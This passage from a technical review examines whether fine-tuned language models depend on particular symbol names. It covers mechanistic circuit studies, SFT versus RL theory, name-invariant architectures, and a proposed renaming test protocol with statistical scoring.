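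Replacing the output of a fairly small set of early and middle heads pushed the model towards this answer. To test the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern the same but swapped the two tokens of the unfinished example. Certain later heads then changed which token the model preferred. The researchers also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after nearly all the heads were off.

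Yang and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and in two other tasks, letter-string analogies and word analogies. GPT-2, an older and weaker family, did badly on the pattern task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads. They add that different tasks may use different heads, so a model may have several such circuits rather than one for all reasoning.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can handle only familiar symbols. But the task is much smaller than a planning problem, and the causal tests used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The variables were also not fully abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular tokens. The researchers suggest that this might explain why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it. It might also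 explain some of the drops in renaming tests on models without further fine-tuning.

A model can also have this machinery and still score badly. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the same three stages in three model families and found them already working while accuracy was still low. With one example in the prompt, accuracy was 17%. Inserting internal activity recorded with a different number of examples raised it to 88%. A low score on a new task therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks this machinery, because the prompt may not have activated it strongly enough.

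### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

All of this concerns what pretraining produces. No published study seems to have compared these heads in the same model before and after SFT, so we don't know whether SFT strengthens them, weakens them or leaves them unused.

Studies of other circuits differ on how much fine-tuning changes them. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) summarises several earlier studies as showing that fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits instead of creating new ones. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* used mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning greatly improved performance. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between them changed a lot. Earlier studies had mostly used tasks that the base model could already do, which may be why they found less change.

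Neither a stronger circuit nor the near-identical representations of the PyLang and Python models show whether a circuit depends on names. A stronger circuit could still respond only to familiar ones. A more direct study would repeat the pattern-swapping test on one model before SFT, after SFT with fixed names, and after SFT with varied names. If fixed names tie the model's skill to particular symbols, the abstraction heads should lose influence over the answer after SFT with fixed names but not after SFT with varied names. If they kept their influence and the model still failed on new names, the problem would probably be in a later stage, such as turning the variable back into a token.

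### Varied data and symbolic mechanisms

The nearest existing experiment uses models trained from scratch. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a version of the pattern task with one example before the unfinished one. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the pattern differently from large pretrained models.

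To measure how much a network relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb averaged its internal activity at the end of many ABA examples and, separately, many ABB examples. They then gave the network a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its activity and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network switched to the answer that fits the other pattern.

They also built a symbolic cue into the training data by giving some tokens a fixed role, so that half of these appeared only as A and half only as B. When all tokens had fixed roles, a network could recognise the pattern by identifying the example's last token, without comparing it with the others. The flip rate fell from 98% with no fixed roles to almost zero when all tokens had them, even though the networks still solved nearly all new problems of the same kind.

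Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been A now appeared as B. Networks trained with 100 tokens and fixed roles failed, but those trained with many more tokens passed, even when every token's role had been fixed. Perhaps memorising the roles of 10,000 tokens is harder than learning to compare two tokens, so networks rely on fixed roles only when there are few tokens.

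The two measures don't quite agree. Without fixed roles, 100-token networks had a flip rate of only 5%, so the fall from 98% presumably comes from networks with larger vocabularies, the ones that passed the reversed test. Either these networks solved reversed problems by a mechanism that the intervention doesn't affect, or they developed the symbolic mechanism later in training, after Li and Webb had measured the flip rate. A low flip rate is therefore weaker evidence of dependence on names than a failure on reversed roles.

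Other kinds of variety helped too. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. Much longer training on small vocabularies also raised it. The type of network mattered less, and even a network without attention reached 100% when trained on varied data. The benefit of variety agrees with the Sokoban experiments, where varied commands made the model use the prompt. But a pretrained model starts with some symbolic machinery, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how their results carry over to large models with post-training.

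### Directions that turn during SFT

Jin and colleagues examined the parameters of fine-tuned models, instead of their circuits, to explain why accuracy under a changed rule falls during SFT and partly recovers with RL. They saw this pattern in the card game, the navigation task, and a third task about the ranks and determinants of matrices.

A language model stores most of its parameters in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix $M$ as

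$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

and so splits it into separate channels. Each channel responds to one direction of input, given by a column of $V$, and produces one direction of output, given by a column of $U$. The matching number in $\Sigma$, called a singular value, is the strength of the channel. Suppose a channel has strength 3. An input of length 1 along its direction produces an output of length 3, and an input at right angles to it produces nothing. If the channel's input direction turns by 30 degrees towards the second input while its strength stays the same, the first input produces 2.6 and the second 1.5. The channel is as strong as before, but it responds to different things.

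Jin and colleagues found that the strengths hardly changed during SFT or RL, but the directions turned as accuracy under new rules fell and recovered. They also edited the matrices by hand to test the effect on performance. In their interpretation, SFT quickly turns important directions towards the training task, and RL slowly moves them to a more robust arrangement.

This describes where the change happens better than it explains why transfer fails. If a matrix changes but its singular values don't, its singular vectors must have changed direction. We also don't know what those directions represent. In the card game, rotating them could strengthen the link between a king and the number 10, which would be binding to a symbol, or weaken general arithmetic, which would be drift.

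Jin and colleagues also think RL helps because it rewards every correct solution. For the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, it rewards both (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 and 4 + 10 × (7 − 5).

### A theory of common and rare methods

Hou and colleagues prove a theorem based on a similar idea. In their simplified model, each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer stands for a different method of solving it. The prompt mixes filler tokens with clue tokens, each of which points to one method. Pretraining has already linked every clue to its answer and every filler token to a wrong answer. The network has a single attention layer, and training adjusts only how strongly each question attends to each token.

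The SFT data for each question contains one common method and many rare ones. Let $p$ be the share of a question's training answers that use a given method. RL rewards the total probability of all correct answers. After a single training step, both the SFT and RL models almost always answer ordinary prompts correctly.

The out-of-domain prompts contain only one kind of clue, so only one method works. RL succeeds on all of them, with an error of order $K^{-3}$. For SFT, the result depends on how common the method was in training:

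$$p \ge \frac{1}{\log K}:\ \text{error of order } K^{-3} \qquad\qquad p \le \frac{1}{K}:\ \text{probability correct} \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is roughly because SFT increases attention to a clue in proportion to how often the clue's method appears in the answers. If a prompt's only clue belongs to a rare method, too much attention stays on the filler.

For $K = 100$, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6, the upper threshold is about 21.7% and the lower one is 1%. If a method appears in a quarter of the training answers to a question, SFT learns to use it on prompts where no other method is available. If it appears in one answer in 200, SFT gets those prompts right at most half the time. The theorem doesn't cover frequencies between the thresholds, such as 5%. The results hold for large $K$, so these percentages illustrate the thresholds and aren't predictions for a real model.

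At most four of the 100 methods can reach the upper threshold of 21.7%, because shares can't add up to more than 100%. The thresholds are shares of the data, so collecting eight times as many solutions in the same proportions doesn't bring a rare method closer to them, though it does make the method less likely to be missing by chance.

This affects how well the theorem explains Hou and colleagues' experiments on real models. They used a language model to label the methods in solutions to mathematics problems. It identified 138 methods, and they counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Larger datasets covered more rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on questions from other subjects. However, the number of times a method appears grows with the dataset even if its share stays the same. The largest dataset also contained about 98,000 solutions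 with wrong final answers and 39,000 with correct ones, whereas the theory assumes that SFT trains only on correct answers.

RL's success in the theorem also depends on generous assumptions. The theorem assumes that RL optimises the exact average reward over all $K$ answers, so no trial and error is needed to find a method. Belcamino and colleagues' base model could seldom find one that way.

The theorem is about coverage of methods, not symbols. Every clue in the out-of-domain prompts is a token that the model already links to the right answer. If we renamed a clue, the model wouldn't link it to any answer, and both SFT and RL would fail. The theory therefore can't explain why RL did better than answer-only SFT when the Sokoban commands changed. It fits the domain-template explanation more closely, because the SFT model has learned the common methods and fails when a problem needs a rare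 one. It also suggests adding training solutions that use rare methods, since renaming the terms in solutions that all use the same method doesn't make any other method more common.

Another simplified model shows that imitating worked steps can sometimes teach a whole procedure. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, train a small attention model on the first few steps of gradient descent. This method gradually improves an estimate, here to fit a line or its equivalent in more dimensions. With enough tasks and steps, the model learns the exact rule and can continue for more steps than it was trained on. For a problem with 96 dimensions, at least 96 data points per task and five steps per solution, it needs more than about 24 tasks. However, most of the model is fixed in a form that suits gradient descent, and nothing in it corresponds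 to changing names.

### A network that ignores names

In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) build a network that cannot depend on the names of interchangeable symbols, such as the variables in a logical formula, so the model does not have to learn to ignore those names during training.

Their network processes one copy of the input for each such symbol. In each copy, one symbol gets a special mark and all the others get the same placeholder. For "a and not b", the first copy is "this and not other" and the second is "other and not this". The network uses the same parameters for every copy and exchanges information between copies through averages. Renaming the variables changes which copy belongs to which name but not the calculations. Işık and Li prove that the answer therefore stays the same apart from the new names, so the network satisfies $f(t(x)) = t(f(x))$ exactly.

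They tested it on two tasks. In propositional logic, the network has to find truth values that make a formula true. In temporal logic, it has to write a sequence of states that satisfies conditions about time, such as one thing staying true until another happens. An ordinary transformer trained on the full data solved 95.6% of the propositional problems and 98.2% of the temporal ones.

Işık and Li then made two worse versions of the training data. In one, the variables always first appeared in the answer in the same order, so a model could memorize that order. The other kept only a tenth of the examples. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

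| Task | Training data | Ordinary transformer | Ordinary, with renamed training examples | Symbol-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Fixed order | 41.6 | 93.9 | 98.0 |
| Propositional logic | One-tenth | 63.3 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| Temporal logic | Fixed order | 34.1 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Temporal logic | One-tenth | 87.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 |

Invariance removed nearly all the damage when the main obstacle was a cue in the names, but so did the much simpler method of renaming the training examples. When there were too few examples, the invariant network still did best, but it got almost 30% of the propositional problems wrong. Its answers never changed when names were changed, so dependence on names can't explain any of those mistakes.

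A similar limit appears on problems with more variables and longer formulas than in training. The invariant network had a large advantage in propositional logic, where the difficulty lies in how the variables relate to one another, but in temporal logic all the methods did about equally well. Işık and Li conclude that reasoning about time was the bottleneck there. When they removed the parts that let the copies exchange information, the network still ignored names, but its accuracy in propositional logic fell from 95.1% to 72.4% because it could no longer relate the variables to one another properly.

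By contrast, GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model tested for comparison, solved 99.7% of the propositional problems, but for formulas with five variables it gave a different solution after almost every renaming. Most of those solutions must have been correct, since different truth assignments can satisfy the same formula. A model can therefore reason well even if renaming variables changes which answer it picks, and complete insensitivity to names doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

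The design is also hard to extend to ordinary language models. Someone has to specify in advance which symbols are interchangeable, the computation required grows with their number, and the network can't invent new names, which programmers often need to do. Işık and Li were able to convert an ordinary trained transformer to a simpler version of the design with a little fine-tuning. The converted model could handle ten variables instead of five, but its accuracy on five-variable propositional problems fell from 95.6% to 90.6%.

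## How to test a given model

The protocol below changes names and structure separately and also tests the base model, a combination that few of the experiments so far have used. Its examples come from planning, but it suits any task in which the prompt states the rules and a program can check the answer.

### Two trained copies and four cells

The test compares two copies of a base model, trained on the same problems in the same order so that only the names differ. In the first copy's training problems, each name always means the same thing. In the second copy's, every example uses new names and defines them in the prompt, as in the prompt-diversity training that worked in Sokoban.

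*Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) shows a practical way to choose the names. The researchers trained models to pick out the premises that prove a conclusion. A program generated each set of premises as an abstract graph, then filled in random invented words such as "wug" and "blump". Each set appeared with ten different assignments of words.

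Invented words are a good choice for the fixed names too, because Belcamino and colleagues had trouble separating the effect of meaningful names from that of consistent ones, and invented words avoid this problem. If all the names are invented, the base model should do equally well with old and new ones, which provides a check on the test items. But a developer testing a model already in use has to use the names from its training data.

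The next step is to test both copies and the base model in four cells that combine trained or new structures with old or new names. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) formally defines one cell, trained structures with new names. It defines fresh-symbol generalisation as success on test examples that follow the same templates as the training examples but use entirely new symbols.

*COGS* (2020), an older test with a similar division, has networks turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Some test sentences put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it had not appeared in training, while others put familiar words into a new structure. The networks did better on the familiar structures, and their accuracy on nearly all the new ones was at or near zero.

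The cell with new structures and old names is the hardest to build, because the old names have to keep their old meanings. Suppose the training domains covered stacking blocks and driving trucks. A new domain could have trucks carry crates between depots where cranes stack them. "On", "at" and "drive" would keep their meanings, but solving the problems would require a different procedure. The version with new names would use the same problems, with only the names changed.

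The five explanations of poor transfer predict the following scores for the copy trained with fixed names. The last column gives the prediction for the copy trained with varied names.

| Explanation | Trained structure, old names | Trained structure, new names | New structure, old names | New structure, new names | Copy trained with varied names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to symbols | High | Low | Partial at best | Low | High on trained structures with any names; better on new structures only if symbols were the only obstacle |
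| Domain templates | High | High | Low | Low | Same pattern |
| Drift | High | Below the base model | Below the base model | Below the base model | Same pattern, unless this copy drifts less |
| Too little training or too weak a base model | Modest | Modest or low | Low | Low | Same pattern; both copies improve with more training or a stronger base model |
| Sound reasoning, wrong notation | High | Low, but high when scored by the old names | High | Low, but high when scored by the old names | High in all four cells |

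Scoring by the old names, as in the fake-environment test, separates the first explanation from the last.

Two other pairs are harder to separate. Domain templates and a general skill that is too weak for new domains can both produce high scores on trained structures and low scores on new ones. A larger model might do better on new structures, but it might also hold more templates. Drift and binding to symbols look the same wherever the base model scores close to zero, because the fine-tuned model can't score much lower. Intervening on the components that carry a symbol's role might help distinguish them, but this requires access to the model's internals.

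### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning

We can measure how much fine-tuning increased a model's reliance on particular symbols by taking the accuracy the fine-tuned model loses when symbols are renamed and subtracting the accuracy the base model loses. We can call this difference the excess renaming loss.

Consider an invented example. A fine-tuned model attempts 200 problems, each with its original names and again with new ones.

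| | Solved with new names | Not solved with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with original names | 90 | 60 |
| Not solved with original names | 10 | 40 |

Accuracy falls from 150 out of 200, or 75%, to 100 out of 200, or 50%. To find out whether chance could explain the drop, we can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 70 problems where the two results differ. If renaming made no difference, about half of these should go each way. The test statistic is

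$$\frac{(60-10)^2}{60+10} = \frac{2500}{70} \approx 35.7$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so a value of 35.7 is very strong evidence that renaming hurt this model.

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses McNemar's test to look for token bias, which it defines as a predictable shift in a model's output when the wording of a problem changes but the logic doesn't. Many of its problems involve the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known case, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

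The researchers put the Linda problem in the prompt as a worked example, followed by a new problem of the same kind. In another version of the prompt, they changed the name in the example from Linda to Bob. Of 500 problems, GPT-4-turbo solved 110 only when the example was about Linda and 13 only when it was about Bob. For GPT-4o the counts were 14 and 18, so the name had no clear effect, although the results changed on 32 problems. But when the prompt asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, the counts were 64 and 22.

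Jiang and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet genuine reasoners. The test supports the narrower claim that changing a name shifted accuracy in one direction by more than chance would explain. They also describe two refinements to the test. When ten or fewer results change, it is better to calculate the exact probability, as for coin tosses. If six results change and all get worse, for example, the probability of a split that uneven is 1 in 32. A tester who compares many models or cells should also correct for the number of tests, since some will look significant by luck. The researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

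Suppose that the base model in the invented example falls from 40% to 36%. The excess loss is then 25 − 4 = 21 points. McNemar's test doesn't measure the uncertainty in this figure, because it covers only one model's loss. If the base model solved 20 problems only with the original names and 12 only with the new ones, the 95% interval for the excess loss would be roughly 12 to 30 points, assuming the two losses are independent. Most of the renaming loss in this example therefore seems to come from fine-tuning.

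Excess loss can mislead when the base model's score is low. If the base model had fallen from 3% to 2%, the excess loss would be 24 points, more than in the original example. But both models would have lost a third of their accuracy. The base model might depend on names just as heavily as the fine-tuned one, and the excess loss might arise only because the fine-tuned model started with a higher score.

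The fraction of the improvement that carries over to new names gives a different result. In the original example, fine-tuning adds 35 points with the original names and 14 with new ones, so 40% of the improvement carries over. With the weaker base model, it adds 72 and 48 points, so 67% carries over. A tester should report both measures and include some problems that the base model can often solve, perhaps when given a few worked examples in its prompt.

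Xie and colleagues point out a similar problem with their memorisation score for logic puzzles. A model gets a low score if it solves the puzzles by reasoning, but also if it can't solve them at all, so they say accuracy needs a separate check. Very high accuracy is also a problem. In another of Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, given three worked examples, changed from right to wrong or the reverse on only one of 400 problems, which is too few to detect an effect.

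### Making the test items comparable

New names should take as many tokens as the old ones. A name that splits into four tokens instead of one lengthens the prompt and the answer and gives the model more chances to make an error.

It also helps to test several kinds of new names. The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues trained on invented words lost little accuracy with new invented words, but much more with symbols such as `x2435`. A tester who used only such symbols might conclude that a copy trained on varied words depends on particular names, when it had only failed to handle an unfamiliar kind of name.

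The new structures should also be about as difficult as the trained ones, since longer plans give the model more chances to make a mistake. Testers can match the length of the shortest plan, the number of objects and the number of legal actions at each step. Length was a problem in *COGS*, where correct answers to sentences with unusually deep nesting averaged 43 tokens and incorrect ones averaged 83.

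When the task has yes-or-no answers, half the correct answers should be yes. A model that always answers yes has no renaming loss, because it gives the same answer whatever the names are. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) found that most of 29 models leaned towards yes or no regardless of the logic. It scores each model by its accuracy on questions where yes is correct or on questions where no is correct, whichever is lower, so a model that always answers yes scores zero. Only nine of the 29 beat chance. The wording of the question should also stay the same across the four cells, since the paper found differences of up to 64 points between questions with the same meaning but different forms of negation.

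The scoring program should record separately whether an answer is readable, legal (meaning it follows the rules) and correct. Otherwise, a plan in the wrong format gets the same score as a legal plan that never reaches the goal. If only the share of legal plans drops after renaming, the model probably has trouble with the notation or the rules. If its plans stay legal but stop reaching the goal, it more likely has trouble choosing useful actions.

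### Repeating the training and adding domains

One training run isn't enough, even with thousands of test problems. McNemar's test can show that a result would probably hold for other problems of the same kind, but not that a copy trained with a different random seed would behave the same way. Training each copy with three or more seeds would give some idea of this variation.

Each run also needs tests at several checkpoints, because scores can fall early in training and recover later. The tester should decide in advance which checkpoint to report. Choosing the one with the best scores on renamed problems would make the model look less dependent on names than it usually is.

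The number of held-out domains matters more than the number of problems in each. If a model fails in both of two held-out domains, the calculation used for Rover and Briefcase gives an upper limit of 78% on the share of domains in which it could solve problems. The limit falls to about 26% if the model fails in all of ten domains, and to 14% if it fails in all of twenty.

It also helps to vary the number of training domains, for example from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, while keeping the total number of examples the same. If accuracy in held-out domains rises steadily, earlier failures may have been due to a lack of variety. If it stays near zero while accuracy in the training domains stays high, the model is probably learning a separate template for each domain, although it might also be too small to learn a general procedure.

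Finally, the tester should check that the base model can solve problems in each held-out domain, either immediately or after brief training on a few hundred of them. If it can't, the fine-tuned copy's failure there is no evidence that its training tied it to symbols. Giving the fine-tuned copies the same brief training is also useful, because a copy that learns a new domain faster than the base model has carried something over from its fine-tuning, even if it scored zero at first. In the scheduling experiments, practice on graphs helped with English problems only after the model had some training in English.

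### Generating the problems

Writing thousands of matched problems by hand would be slow and prone to error. Two recent methods automate the work for logic problems.

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering. The tester gives a program two related inputs and checks whether its outputs are related in the expected way, without needing to know the correct output. Here the program is a language model, and each input is a set of premises with a conclusion that the model has to judge true, false or unknown.

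The method takes each problem in formal logic and applies one of 20 rules that can't change the answer. A language model then translates the result into English. One rule renames particular objects, and another renames properties and relations. The rest rewrite formulas, rearrange or repeat premises, or alter the conclusion, for instance by adding "or five times five equals one".

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 3,091 pairs of problems. The share of pairs with conflicting answers ranged from 20.8% for Claude to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. On average, renaming produced conflicting answers in 33.1% of pairs, changes to the conclusion in 33.8%, and changes to the premises in 16.3%.

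However, the paper's example of a failure under renaming seems faulty. In the original problem, a text-summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", which together with the other premises implies that supervised learning was used. In the renamed version, the matching premise is only that anything used to train the model has the property `Pre1`. Without a premise that something was used, the conclusion doesn't follow, so the tested model was right to answer "unknown".

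Zhou and colleagues estimate from a sample of 360 that 1.38% of the conflicts are false alarms, but this rate is hard to trust. GPT-5.4 first screened the sample for changes of meaning, and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged, so they would have missed any fault it did not flag.

The renamed example also has stilted sentences such as "For all x, if x has property Pre6", while the original is in ordinary English, and this change of style could itself affect the answer. To avoid this, a tester can translate both versions from formal logic in the same way, keeping the original names in one. Reordering the premises alone also produced conflicts in 14.8% of pairs, so some conflicts have nothing to do with names.

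The two renaming rules can supply the problems with new names for the four-cell design, and the other rules can show whether a model depends on format or word order. The tester should still score the answers for correctness, because a consistency check counts a pair as a pass when the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions. With the study's standard prompt, this happened on 13.9% to 22.2% of the pairs, depending on the model.

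*Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) changes the logic of a problem instead of its names. A program replaces one operator with another (for example, "left of" becomes "right of", or "or" becomes "and"), and a solver checks whether the answer is still the same. If a red book is to the left of both a green one and a blue one, swapping the green and blue books changes the arrangement but not which book is furthest left.

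These edits hardly affected average accuracy. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, Gemma3-27B scored 81.2% before any edits and 82.1% after two. But its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 26.9% of the problems that allowed two edits. The average partly hides this because it counts the model's original answer for every problem that didn't allow a second edit.

A model can ignore an edit that keeps the answer the same and still be right, so edits that change the answer are a better test of whether it follows the logic. A single edit that changed the answer lowered Gemma3-27B's accuracy on FOLIO by 23.3 points, while single edits that kept the answer raised it by 3.6. The seven models that Thatikonda and colleagues tested gave the old answer to between 15.9% and 42.0% of the FOLIO problems whose answer had changed. Some of these must be ordinary mistakes that happened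 to match the old answer, since there are only three possible answers. On a set of ordering puzzles, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points when the answer changed, and it gave the old answer 3.4% of the time, so even a small model can follow changed relations when the puzzles are easy enough.

Because the edits leave most of the wording alone, they are an easy way to produce problems with old names and slightly different structures. They can't replace entirely new domains, though, because a block-stacking problem with one changed condition is still so similar to the original that a model might solve it with a block-stacking template.

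### Results that would count against the symbol hypothesis

Most of the explanations predict a low score on new structures, so that result doesn't distinguish between them. Trained structures with new names provide a much stronger test of the symbol hypothesis. If fine-tuning with fixed names greatly improved a model, and it kept nearly all of the improvement when every name changed, its skill could not depend much on those names. If it also failed on new structures with old names, in domains that the base model could learn with brief training, domain templates would be a better explanation.

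The excess renaming loss supports this conclusion only if it is small as well as statistically insignificant. With 200 problems, as in the invented example, the uncertainty is about 9 points in either direction, so a serious loss could go unnoticed. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points would take roughly 1,900 problems if the results varied as much as in that example.

Names could matter without being the main obstacle to transfer. Suppose the copy trained with varied names had no renaming loss but did no better than the other copy on new structures. Training would then have removed the dependence on names without producing transfer, so something else must be preventing it. Belcamino and colleagues' scores of zero on Rover and Briefcase support this explanation, but only weakly, for the reasons given earlier.

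The strongest form of the hypothesis is that nothing useful the model learned in fine-tuning transfers when the symbols change. This would be false if the copy trained with fixed names beat the base model on new structures with new names, provided the gain did not come from format alone. A model that had only learned to write readable answers would also score higher, so the tester could first train the base model briefly on the answer format, using problems that need no planning.
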